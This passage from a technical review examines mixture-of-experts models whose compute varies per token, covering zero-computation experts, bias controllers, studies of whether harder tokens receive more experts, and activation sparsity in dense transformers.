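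Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MoE++*, trained models with such experts from scratch. They used a zero expert, a copy expert that returns its input, and "constant" experts that mix the input with a learned vector. A setting τ in the balancing loss controls how often tokens use them. With $N$ ordinary and $Z$ zero-computation experts, the layer does a share

$$\frac{\tau N}{\tau N + Z}$$

of the expert arithmetic in a standard model of the same size. Their largest model had 16 ordinary and four zero-computation experts per layer, and τ = 0.75, so its share was 75%. It averaged 53.1% on nine tests, against 52.3% for the standard model. In a smaller model, lowering τ from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the share from 80% to 29%. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from 44.6% to 40.0%.

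LongCat-Flash kept only the copy expert. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that copying the input might help training converge faster than outputting zero, but had not tested it.

### Holding the average at eight

Meituan found that without a constraint the model tends to underuse the zero-computation experts. This fits the excess use of ordinary experts in the AdaMoE runs. Training mainly reduces prediction error, and extra experts usually help with that, so reducing the error doesn't favour a zero-computation expert over a useful one.

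Meituan therefore adjusts the biases after every step:

$$\Delta b_i = \mu \left( \frac{K_e}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{N} - \frac{T_i}{K \, T_{\text{all}}} \right)$$

*K* = 12 is the number of places, $K_e$ = 8 is the target average number of ordinary experts working on each token, and *N* = 512 is the total number of ordinary experts. $T_i$ counts the tokens routed to expert *i*, $T_{\text{all}}$ counts all tokens in the batch, and μ sets the speed of adjustment. The first term is the expert's target share of all places, and the second is its actual share.

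The target works out at 1/768, or one token in every 64. If an expert receives 20,000 tokens out of a million instead of its target of 15,625, its share is 0.00167 against a target of 0.00130, and its bias falls by 0.00037μ. Adding the rule up over all 512 experts shows how it also controls total compute:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta b_i = \mu \, \frac{K_e - \bar{n}}{K}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of ordinary experts that worked on each token in the batch. If the average rises to nine, the biases fall by μ/12 in total, and more places go to empty experts. The zero-computation experts need no adjustment, because they receive whatever the ordinary ones leave. Meituan describes this as a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering that reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The published rule contains only the accumulated error.

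After about 20 billion training tokens, the average in every layer settled at its target, with fluctuations under 1%. Meituan recommends large batches and a μ that shrinks over time, because small batches make the control less stable.

### What variable compute gained

Meituan compared two smaller models with the same average compute. The baseline ran eight ordinary experts on every token and used 6 billion active parameters. The second chose 12 experts per token, which could include zero-computation experts. It ran eight ordinary experts on average, and its active parameters ranged from 4.2 to 7.0 billion. The second model had consistently lower loss on held-out text.

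The result favours variable compute, but the second model's router could also choose up to 12 experts at once and add a weighted copy of the input to the output. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from these options and how much came from giving each token a suitable amount of compute. A model that assigned the same spread of expert counts to tokens at random would help to separate the two.

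Jin and colleagues tested zero-computation experts in a model with one billion parameters. Its average over seven tasks was 46.6% without them, 47.2% with only a copy expert and 47.4% with only constant experts. Constant experts do a little more than skip work, since they add a learned vector, and they scored slightly higher, but differences this small could be noise.

### The price hidden in a fixed average

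Suppose a developer could divide a fixed number of experts among tokens perfectly. Let $L_t(n)$ be the prediction error on token *t* when *n* ordinary experts work on it. The best division minimises the total error while keeping the average at $\bar{n}$:

$$\min_{n_1, \dots, n_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(n_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t = T\bar{n}$$

The standard method attaches a multiplier λ to the constraint (a Lagrange multiplier) and minimises

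$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( L_t(n_t) + \lambda n_t \bigr) - \lambda T \bar{n}$$

The last term is a constant, so each token can be treated separately and should get the *n* that minimizes $L_t(n) + \lambda n$. If each extra expert helps less than the one before, this means adding experts until the next one would reduce the error by less than λ. This threshold is the same for every token. It isn't chosen directly, but takes whatever value makes the total use match the budget.

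Three invented tokens show how it works. Each entry in the table is the reduction in error from adding one more expert.

| Token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the" in a stock phrase | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: last digit of a long multiplication | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C: a surname | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

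An average of three experts per token allows nine experts across the three tokens. Giving each token three reduces the error by 1.86. Choosing the nine largest entries in the table reduces it by 2.13, with one expert for A, five for B and three for C. Any penalty per expert between 0.05 and 0.08 produces the same division. If the budget fell to six experts, the penalty would rise above 0.10 and A would get none.

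Now suppose that further training makes B as easy as A, with gains of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. If experts ran only when their gain met a fixed threshold of 0.06, C would get three experts and A and B one each, so total use would fall from nine to five. Under a fixed average, all nine still run. The threshold falls to 0.01, and the four experts that B no longer needs go to tokens that barely benefit from them. A fixed average therefore sets a threshold for using compute when tokens compete for it, but that threshold falls whenever the tokens need less.

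Adding experts one at a time can fail if a computation only works once several experts run together. Suppose a token's first three experts don't reduce its loss and the fourth reduces it by 0.5. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.06$ per expert, using all four is worthwhile because the total penalty of 0.24 is less than the 0.5 reduction, but a procedure that judged each expert separately would stop before the first. If general-purpose reasoning needs several experts at once, this procedure would give it too few, while minimising $L_t(n) + \lambda n$ would not.

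### How close the trained router comes

LongCat-Flash's selection rule has roughly the right form. Assume that the zero-computation experts' biases start at zero, where the controller leaves them. When ordinary expert *i* competes with an empty expert *z* for the last place, it wins if

$$p_i - p_z > -b_i$$

So the ordinary expert's score must exceed the empty one's by $-b_i$. This margin is the same for every token in the batch, as the ideal penalty would be, and the controller raises it when average use is too high.

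But the threshold differs between experts, because the biases that control total compute also equalise the load. A popular expert has a lower bias, so a token that needs it faces a higher threshold. Li notes that the balancing bias affects both specialisation and speed. The threshold also differs between layers, because each layer has its own target of eight experts. A perfect division of the model's whole budget would let a layer with little to contribute run two experts and give the rest to another layer.

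The larger problem is that the router's scores don't measure how much an expert reduces the error. The gradient through the weights $p_i$ shows only whether slightly more or less of each selected expert's output would improve the prediction. The layer never runs the experts it rejected, so the router can't directly compare running one more expert with leaving the place empty. The scores should still carry some information, since training tends to raise the weight of a helpful expert. But an expert with a small weight can have a large effect if its output is large. If its output doubled and its weight halved, its contribution would stay the same, but the router might no longer select it.

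The count of active experts never produces a gradient, because the biases change outside the training objective. Like DeepSeek-V3, LongCat-Flash keeps a balancing loss alongside the biases. This loss divides the ordinary experts into groups, treats all the empty experts as an additional group, and penalises probability placed on groups that exceed their target share. It is the only part of the objective that reacts to compute, and it acts on the average probabilities for the whole micro-batch (the portion of a batch that a chip processes at once), regardless of how much compute an individual token needs. When every group is on target, the penalties are equal and the gradient vanishes, whereas a penalty proportional to compute, λ*C*, would keep pushing use down at any level.

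Meituan's observations of the trained model are only indirect evidence of how well it allocates compute. In the first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation get fewer working experts. The pattern is weaker in the last layer, but in a Chinese example, tokens just before punctuation tend to get fewer. Meituan suggests that early layers respond to the token itself and later ones to how hard the next token is to predict. That fits how a language model works, since the compute at each position goes into predicting the next token. The number of experts a digit gets in the first layer is therefore little evidence of how much compute went into producing that digit.

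Across benchmarks, English text gets more working experts than Chinese or mathematical text. This allocation seems poor if mathematical text benefits most from extra compute, but extra experts don't necessarily help with tokens that are hard to predict. A direct test would add or remove one expert for each token and measure the change in error. In an ideal allocation, adding an expert to any token would reduce error by less than some threshold shared by all tokens, and removing one would increase error by at least that threshold.

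Saving compute on one token doesn't reduce the total, however well the model allocates it. Suppose the model learns to handle a quarter of its tokens with four working experts per layer instead of eight. The average drops to seven, and the controller raises the biases until the average returns to eight. If the easy tokens stay at four, the others must now average 9.3. A heuristic that handles common words with little compute would therefore leave room for longer computations on other tokens. Training doesn't directly favor that heuristic, though, because the benefit reaches other tokens through the biases, which carry no gradient.

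### Later models and slow batches

Meituan kept the design in a larger model, LongCat-2.0, which it announced on 30 June 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026). The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* reports that the model still has zero-computation experts and a controller, and that its active parameters range from 33 to 56 billion. If that range again runs from no ordinary experts to ordinary experts in every place, the average of 48 billion implies that about two thirds of the places go to ordinary experts, as in LongCat-Flash.

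Meituan also added 135 billion parameters of n-gram embeddings to LongCat-2.0, arguing in the model card that the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models "has crossed the sweet spot". These embeddings are stored lists of numbers for short runs of tokens. The model can look them up with very little arithmetic, and storing local word patterns this way uses none of the 12 expert places.

Other developers have mostly stayed with a fixed number of working experts. In Li's table of ten models from 2020 to 2026, only the two LongCat models have a variable compute budget.

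One reason for caution may be latency. Chips process tokens from many requests together, and Li points out that a fixed average over training doesn't limit how slow the slowest responses are, because tokens that need more computation can arrive in the same batch. If tokens were independent, with a standard deviation of 3, the average in a batch of 64 would rarely exceed nine working experts. But tokens from the same text aren't independent, and a server handling mostly English would stay above the overall average while that traffic lasted.

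The 12 places limit the delay. If every token in a batch used all of them, LongCat-Flash would do 50% more expert arithmetic than average but only about 16% more in total, because the rest of the model's arithmetic stays the same. The delay could still exceed that if the extra tokens went to experts on the same chip. Empty experts help because they have almost no parameters, so every chip can hold a copy, as Jin and colleagues note, and tokens that use them don't have to travel to another chip. Li recommends that developers control the variation in compute and the slowest 1% of responses as well as the average.

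## Whether extra compute goes to harder tokens

When the number of working experts can vary, researchers can count the experts each token gets and check whether harder tokens get more. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that compute rises with difficulty, while others found that the two are unrelated. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments define "hard" in four different ways.

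### Four meanings of "hard"

A token can be hard in the sense that the model predicted it badly. The measure for this is the loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token *x* that actually came next. The model can also be uncertain about what comes next, whatever turns out to follow. Entropy, written *H*, measures that uncertainty over all possible next tokens *v*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(x), \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

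In some experiments, a token instead counts as hard if it is rare in the text. Others measure the difficulty of the whole task by how often people or models get the final answer wrong.

These measures can disagree about the same token. If the model gives 99% to one continuation and 1% to another, its entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the loss is 6.6 bits if the unlikely token comes. The fragment "Reykja" is rare, yet the next token is almost certainly "vik", while almost any noun can follow the very common word "the". A solution to an olympiad problem may be very hard to find even though it consists mostly of ordinary words and copied formulas whose tokens are each easy to predict.

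Rarity describes the token the model has just read, while loss and entropy describe its prediction of the next token. None of them shows how much one more expert would help. For example, when a text is about to report the result of a coin toss, the next token has high entropy, but extra compute won't help predict it.

### Loss: expert choice against a fixed cutoff

In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured compute against loss under two routing rules. Both rules let the number of experts vary between tokens, with an average of one routed expert per token in each layer. A shared expert also runs for every token.

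Under one rule, expert choice, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens. In this comparison, it takes them from a single text of about 2,000 tokens. If the text has 2,048 tokens and the layer has 16 routed experts, each expert takes 128. A token that scores 0.5 for an expert is taken if the 128th-highest score is 0.2, but not if it is 0.9. Every text gets exactly 2,048 expert runs per layer during training, so a difficult text can't receive more than an easy one.

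The other rule, expert threshold routing, gives each expert *i* a cutoff $c_i$ and runs it on every token that scores above the cutoff. After each training batch, the cutoff moves slightly towards $s_i$, the score that would have given the expert its fair share of that batch:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.999\, c_i + 0.001\, s_i$$

With half a million tokens per batch, the cutoff reflects roughly the last 500 million tokens. It is fixed when training ends, so in use, a text full of high-scoring tokens gets more compute without reducing the compute for other texts.

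Under expert choice, the number of experts rose steadily with a token's loss. Under cutoffs, the number varied less, rising to a peak and then falling as loss increased. Both rules assigned more experts to tokens near the start of a text, but the first token got about ten experts under expert choice and about two under cutoffs.

Expert choice, the rule with the rising curve, followed loss most closely but predicted text worst. In a 12-layer model with 575 million parameters, of which 195 million are active, the loss on held-out text was 2.910 with expert choice, 2.893 with ordinary routing, which gives every token one expert, and 2.844 with cutoffs.

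Part of this comes from a mismatch between training and use. Expert choice depends on later tokens, so Sun and colleagues had to switch to cutoffs for the evaluation. But even during training, expert choice within one text had a higher loss than expert choice over a pool of 64,000 tokens (2.874 against 2.836).

A curve that falls at high loss may even be correct. Tokens with almost no loss leave little to gain, and some tokens with very high loss, such as a stranger's surname, may be impossible to predict from the text, so an extra expert could help most on tokens in between. This is a conjecture, because the comparison did not add or remove experts at chosen tokens. Expert choice over 512,000 tokens also predicted text as well as cutoffs did (2.843).

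Position may also explain some of the rising curve. The first tokens of a text have little context, so their loss tends to be high, and expert choice routing gives them by far the most experts.

### Rarity: ProbMoE, LD-MoLE and ReMoE

Three methods give more experts to rarer tokens. In *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) start from a router that gives each expert *j* its own probability $p_j$ of running. They then weigh every possible set *S* of experts, as long as its size lies between a chosen minimum and maximum:

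$$P(S) \propto \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)$$

During training the model samples a set of experts, and at inference it runs the most probable set. A set's weight is the product of the probabilities of the experts it includes and one minus the probability of each expert it leaves out, so adding an expert raises the weight only if its probability is above one half. Suppose four experts have probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The first three together have weight 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the first two and 0.11 for all four, so three run. Tokens don't compete with each other for experts, and the objective doesn't penalize using more of them, so the total number used can vary within the permitted range.

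Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, eight of which normally run on each token. Over 656,000 tokens, the average number of experts used per token fell gradually from rare tokens to common ones.

However, their examples don't fit this pattern well. The tokens with the most experts include the line break, the colon and the question mark, which are among the most common tokens. Those with the fewest include "Meat", "downward" and the numbers 5 and 16. Uncertainty about the next token explains the list better, since almost anything can follow a line break or a colon. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the extra experts go to tokens whose meaning depends on their surroundings.

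The experiments agree little on which individual tokens get more compute. ProbMoE gave numbers few experts, whereas Sun and colleagues found that numerical results got more compute than common content words in a passage from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

Zhao and colleagues also compared tasks, using OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, which normally runs four of its 60 routed experts. The table shows what share of the usual number of experts each task used, and how its score changed compared with the same method at a fixed number of experts.

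| Task | OLMoE: experts used | OLMoE: change in score | Qwen1.5-MoE: experts used | Qwen1.5-MoE: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 84.5% | −0.04 | 75% | +2.70 |
| Translation | 82% | +0.36 | 75% | +3.22 |
| Grade-school maths | 80% | −1.82 | 75% | −4.29 |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the OLMoE ordering as a response to task difficulty, but the differences are small. On average, a token used 6.8 experts in law and 6.4 in maths. In another maths test on OLMoE, with a range of four to eight experts, the average was only 5.0, so the setting mattered more than the task. On Qwen1.5-MoE, all three tasks used three experts out of four, which looks more like a lower limit than a response to difficulty.

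Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately for each task, with 927 examples for law, 11,639 for translation and 7,473 for maths. The model may have used more experts on law because it had adapted to that task least.

Maths was also the only task whose score clearly fell on both models when the number of experts could vary. If the router had given maths fewer experts because maths needed fewer, the score should not have fallen. The test sets for law and translation had only 100 questions each, so their gains may be noise.

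Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LD-MoLE*, found a similar link with frequency in a different kind of expert. They added eight small experts to existing models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each is a LoRA module, a compact correction that leaves the original parameters in place. Their router computes the weight of expert *i* from its score $u_i$:

$$p_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{u_i - \tau}{1 - \lambda}\right)$$

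where τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1, and a small network predicts λ separately for each token. With scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, setting λ to 0 gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so two experts run. Raising λ to 0.7 leaves only the first expert, and lowering it to −1 runs all three. At least one expert always runs.

Among the 200 most common tokens, the more frequent ones activated fewer experts. Rare words fall well outside that range. Zhuang and colleagues note that the very frequent tokens tend to come from the prompt and its context, and the training objective covers only the answer. Experts activated at prompt positions can therefore help only indirectly, through their effect on later tokens. The trend may reflect the difference between prompt and answer as much as the difference between common and rare tokens.

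Zhuang and colleagues add that ReMoE, another method from 2025, showed the same pattern when its developers trained a model from scratch. ReMoE sets negative expert scores to zero and runs every expert with a positive score, instead of ranking the experts.

### Uncertainty but not task difficulty: ZEDA

Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, compared compute with both uncertainty and task difficulty in a single model. Their method, ZEDA, converts a trained model that uses a fixed number of experts per token into one where the number varies. It adds null experts like AdaMoE's, called zero experts, and leaves the number of places unchanged. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 ordinary experts and eight places per layer, and they added 64 zero experts.

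The converted model then learns to imitate the original. It trains first on answers that the original wrote and then on its own answers, with the original's probabilities as the target for each token. A balancing loss treats the ordinary experts as one group and the zero experts as another. It counts each zero expert double, so the target share of places for zero experts is

$$\frac{64 \times 2}{128 + 64 \times 2} = 50\%$$

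The actual share was 51.2%. Average accuracy on 11 tests fell from 74.9% to 74.2%, and the model ran about 20% faster. For GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 64 experts and uses four per token, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.8%.

Lv and colleagues also trained a version that always ran half the original number of experts. It averaged 73.0% on Qwen3 and 70.9% on GLM, about a point less than the variable model at the same average compute. As in Meituan's comparison, the variable model could also use more experts on a single token (eight against four), which may account for part of its gain. The gain was largest on the two tests of following instructions, at 3.1 points on Qwen3 and 1.9 on GLM, but these figures are the noisiest because Lv and colleagues ran those tests only once. On maths and on code, the gain was between 0.6 and 0.8 points for both models.

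In 110 of the Qwen3 model's answers, tokens with higher entropy got more working experts, and so did tokens where the converted model's probability differed more from the original's. Tokens in formulas and code got fewer than those in ordinary prose.

The difficulty of the whole problem made almost no difference. MATH-500 contains competition problems that people graded from level 1 to level 5, and AIME is a harder competition.

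| Problems | Accuracy | Average working experts, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 | 95.3% | 3.91 |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 97.1% | 3.82 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 94.0% | 3.80 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.0% | 3.83 |

Lv and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. When the converted model differs a lot from the original on some token, the pressure to imitate the original outweighs the balancing loss, which favours using zero experts. This happens separately for each token, and the training data doesn't label problems as hard.

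The gap between the two models may be the best of these measures for deciding where compute should go. The original model runs eight experts on every token, so the gap partly reflects what the converted model lost by running fewer. A large gap is a sign that more experts would help, whereas high entropy may only mean that the next token is unpredictable.

Entropy is also hard to interpret because it is measured after the computation. If a model correctly works out a middle digit of a long multiplication, the entropy is low when it predicts that digit, even though the digit took a lot of compute. Low entropy may therefore mean that a token needed little compute, or that the compute succeeded.

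Expert compute per token was about the same for easy and hard tasks, so compute per problem grew with the length of the solution. Qwen3 ran in its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and a solution five times as long used about five times as much expert compute.

### Skipping whole layers

Compute can also vary in depth, with some tokens skipping entire layers. Mixture-of-Depths (2024) was an early version for language models. As described in *Subjective Depth & Timescale Transformers* (Wieser, Benfeghoul et al., 2025), a small router scores each token at certain layers, and only a fixed share of tokens, those with the highest scores, goes through the layer. The rest skip it unchanged. Finding the highest scores requires the whole text, which isn't available during generation, so a separate small network has to predict which tokens would be chosen. Mixture-of-Recursions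 (2025) sends tokens through the same block of layers repeatedly and lets some leave earlier than others.

Experts in the same layer run in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs, so none can use another's result. Eight experts can therefore contribute more to the output than two without carrying out a longer chain of reasoning steps. Adding a layer can lengthen the chain, because each layer works on what the previous one produced.

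Wieser and colleagues replaced the router's score with a measure of surprise. In their Subjective Depth Transformer, one layer processes every token in full while a network that uses little compute predicts the change the layer will make. The score combines the size of the actual change with the error of that prediction. The next layer processes only the highest-scoring half of the tokens. A related design, the Subjective Timescale Transformer, predicts the change from the previous token. One version processes every token whose score passes a cutoff instead of a set share of tokens.

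This surprise measure tracks how much a layer changes the model's internal representation of a token. A layer might change the representation of an easy token a great deal, so the measure doesn't match any of the four meanings of "hard".

Wieser and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, so that every other layer could skip tokens. They did not test whether harder tokens received more compute, and their models performed too poorly for such a test to be very informative. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the original model scored 55.9%. The versions that skipped tokens, including the team's own reimplementation of Mixture-of-Depths, scored between 23.3% and 26.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Wieser and colleagues attribute the drop to adapting a finished model without long training from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether variable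 depth helps with hard tokens.

### Where the total is fixed

Whether a method can give a hard problem more compute depends partly on what it holds constant.

| Method | What limits compute | Can one text use more than another? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert choice within one text | An exact average for each text in training | No |
| Expert choice over a large batch | An exact average for the batch in training | Yes, but other texts in the batch get less |
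| Expert threshold routing | An average target in training, fixed cutoffs in use | Yes |
| ProbMoE with a varying number of experts | A minimum and maximum per token | Yes, within the range |
| ZEDA | A soft target of half the places | Yes |
| LD-MoLE | The eight experts available | Yes |
| Mixture-of-Depths and the Subjective Depth Transformer | A set share of tokens at certain layers | No, by design |
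| Subjective Timescale Transformer with a cutoff | The cutoff on the score | Yes |

Letting total compute vary doesn't by itself penalize compute. ZEDA missed its target for expert use when Lv and colleagues cut the balancing loss to a hundredth of its usual strength in an earlier stage of training. Zero experts took only 31.8% of the places, and the model ran about 5.5 ordinary experts per token instead of 3.9. At full strength, the loss kept use near the target but, like LongCat-Flash's balancing loss, it has no further effect once use reaches the target.

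Zhuang and colleagues include an optional term that penalises a token for activating more than two experts. This comes closer to a penalty on every active expert because it applies to each token separately, but tokens that activate two or fewer experts incur no penalty. As they raised the term's strength from zero to 1.0, average accuracy on five tests fell from 84.6% to 83.1%. They left it out of their main experiments, including the comparison with other methods.

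### From rare tokens to hard problems

Even if models use more experts on rare tokens, they may not use more on hard problems. On OLMoE, ProbMoE used the fewest experts on grade-school maths, which needs several steps of reasoning but uses mostly common words and small numbers. ZEDA used slightly fewer experts per token on the hardest problems in MATH-500 than on the easiest.

Rare tokens may need stored knowledge rather than a multi-step procedure. To continue a sentence about an obscure town, the model has to recall a fact that few other sentences use. The prompt "17 × 24 =" contains only common tokens, but continuing it requires a procedure. Running more experts in parallel seems better suited to recalling facts than to carrying out steps, because experts in the same layer can't build on each other's results.

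The ZEDA results weakly support the knowledge explanation. On two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, the converted Qwen3 model used about 4.2 experts per token, compared with 3.9 on the main tests. But Lv and colleagues had not trained the converted model on this kind of question, so it may have used more experts because the material was unfamiliar.

The strongest counterargument is that the router may be supporting reasoning. When a model writes out a solution, it often chooses its approach in the prose between formulas, and those tokens can have high entropy because the solution could go several ways. ZEDA gives more compute to uncertain tokens and to prose. If planning happens there, the router's compute would look unrelated to problem difficulty because easy problems also contain such choices.

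An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying knowledge and reasoning independently. The model would have to answer in a single token so that it couldn't spread the work over written steps. Knowledge questions could ask which country a town is in, with towns ranging from famous to obscure. Reasoning questions could ask for running sums such as "start at 3, add 4, take away 2", using only common tokens, with one to eight operations and a single-digit answer. The total number of expert activations would need to be able to vary between questions, as it can under expert threshold routing. Expert choice within one text fixes that total, so it would hide any difference between questions.

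Researchers would then count the active experts at each position, including the town's name, since the model may recall the fact as soon as it reads the name. If the count rises with the town's obscurity but stays flat as the sums get longer, the extra compute is probably going to something other than reasoning. To check whether it goes to recalling knowledge, they could add invented towns, which have equally unfamiliar names but no facts to recall, and questions that state the answer in the prompt. If the model allocates experts by rarity alone, it would use about as many in all of these cases as it does for the real obscure towns.

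The counts would show only where the router uses more compute, so the researchers should also add or remove one expert at each position and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. Repeating this with an extra pass through a layer would test depth as well. If predictions about obscure towns improve with more experts, but long sums improve only with more passes, then adding experts for a long sum would use more compute without improving the answer.

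## Sparse activations in trained dense networks

A dense network can skip individual hidden units, whereas a router skips whole experts, because many of the network's hidden units output zero on any given token. The fraction of units that output zero is the network's activation sparsity. In some networks it exceeds 90% after ordinary training, even though the training objective does not reward sparsity.

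### The lazy neuron phenomenon

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, studied T5, a text model from Google, and vision transformers, which classify images. Both have the simple two-matrix feed-forward block:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output parameters of hidden unit *i*, and σ is ReLU, which sets negative values of $k_i \cdot x$ to zero. Li and colleagues counted a unit as active when its value was above zero, and averaged the share of active units over many tokens. Vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth function whose output is almost never exactly zero, so the team replaced it with ReLU to measure sparsity. Accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 47.6%.

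Before training, about half the units are active, because random parameters give positive and negative totals equally often. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% of units were active in the base-sized T5, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. Each layer has 3,072 hidden units, so about 83 were active for a typical token. The shares were nearly the same on text that T5 hadn't trained on. In the vision transformer, 6.3% of units were active.

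Larger models were sparser. In a T5 with 32 layers, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their units active. Making the layers wider also lowered the percentage of active units but raised their number, and compute depends on the number. For example, 4% of 3,000 units is 120, while 3% of 12,000 is 360. The wider layer would then need three times as much work for the second matrix.

A low average could also come from a layer in which a few units always run and the rest never do. Li and colleagues checked this by running 409,600 tokens through T5's first layer. A few units were active on about half the tokens, and 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth. None was dead (inactive on every token), and the least used was active on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four. So different tokens use different units, as a saving in computation that varies with the input would require.

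### Why most units end up at zero

One possible cause of this sparsity is that real data have a compact structure, which a few units can capture. Li and colleagues tested this on vision transformers by removing that structure, using random labels in one run and replacing the images with random pixels in another. Every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units active. Another possible cause is that large networks have spare capacity when they fit a limited set of data. To test this, a third run used random images with random labels and never repeated an image. The middle layers became denser, with 10% to 20% of units active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

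Li and colleagues tentatively attribute the rest to the first steps of training, and a short calculation shows how. Let $a_i$ be the value of an active unit, *y* the correct output and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j - y \rVert^2$ the error. The gradient of the error with respect to $a_i$ is

$$v_i \cdot \Bigl(\sum_j a_j v_j - y\Bigr)$$

At the start of training, the output parameters are random with mean zero, and independent of *y* and of each other. On average, every term therefore cancels except $a_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2$, which is positive. Training then lowers the unit's value, which reduces the error because an untrained unit adds noise to the output. This argument stops applying once the output parameters have learned something about *y*, but by then many units may already be at zero.

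This calculation does not include running time. The units switch off because that improves predictions, and T5 performed all the multiplications by zero throughout training. Natural sparsity is therefore poor evidence of a speed prior, even though it could make a network faster.

### Layers that behave differently

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) tracked sparsity during the training of a six-layer text model with 32,768 hidden units per layer. They counted the units active on one token, anywhere in a text of 512 tokens, and anywhere in a batch of 8,192.

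| Layer | Active on one token | Active somewhere in a text | Active somewhere in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers use a similar share of their units on a single token. Across tokens, the first layer repeatedly uses the same small group of units, while the last layer uses nearly all of its units, each one rarely. In the first layer, 84% of the units were active at the start of training but later became inactive.

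This conflicts with the T5 result, where no first-layer unit was dead. The smaller sample doesn't explain the difference, because 99% of T5's units were active on more than 1% of tokens, and such a unit would be active about 80 times in a batch of 8,192. But Wild and Anderson's layer was about ten times as wide as T5's, and other training settings gave different results. With a lower learning rate, 37% of the first layer's units were active at least once in a batch, instead of 13%.

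The silent units had become useless early in training. After 50,000 of a million training steps, Wild and Anderson permanently set to zero every unit that was inactive in one batch, about 30% of the total, and the model finished with the same accuracy. When they silenced an equal share of units at random, performance collapsed. They also trained a new model with only as many units in each layer as the first model had ended up using. It left a similar fraction of these silent and predicted worse. So a large share of zeros doesn't mean that a smaller network would have learned as well. The extra units seem to matter early in training, even if the finished network doesn't use them.

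### Exact zeros in current models

Most current language models wouldn't show these zeros, because their feed-forward blocks have changed. They use three matrices instead of two:

$$y = W_2 \bigl( A(W_1 x) \odot W_3 x \bigr)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the output of the gate matrix $W_1$ determines how much each entry of $W_3 x$ is scaled. The function *A* is usually SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. For an input of −3, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives −0.14, which is small but which the hardware has to process like any other nonzero number.

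Methods that skip exact zeros therefore don't carry over directly to current models, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They asked how much activation sparsity a trained model can tolerate, and found that larger models tolerate more. But according to *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026), the same study found that a model with 8 billion parameters can reach at most 40% sparsity before quality falls by 1%.

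Models that keep a ReLU-type function still produce many exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports an average of 92.7% for Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses squared ReLU. In Modded-NanoGPT, a small research model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the three-matrix block and ReLU. An average token used 911 of 5,632 units per layer, so 84% were at zero. The same model scored 47.1% on a set of tests with SiLU and 46.4% with ReLU. Most developers have chosen that small gain in quality over the zeros.

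### Why a zero saves nothing by default

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. To skip zeros, the software must find them, record where the nonzero entries are, and fetch scattered pieces of the next matrix from memory. Cetin and colleagues note that on modern GPUs, the official routines for sparse matrices often run slower than routines that multiply everything, even when the sparse ones do far less arithmetic.

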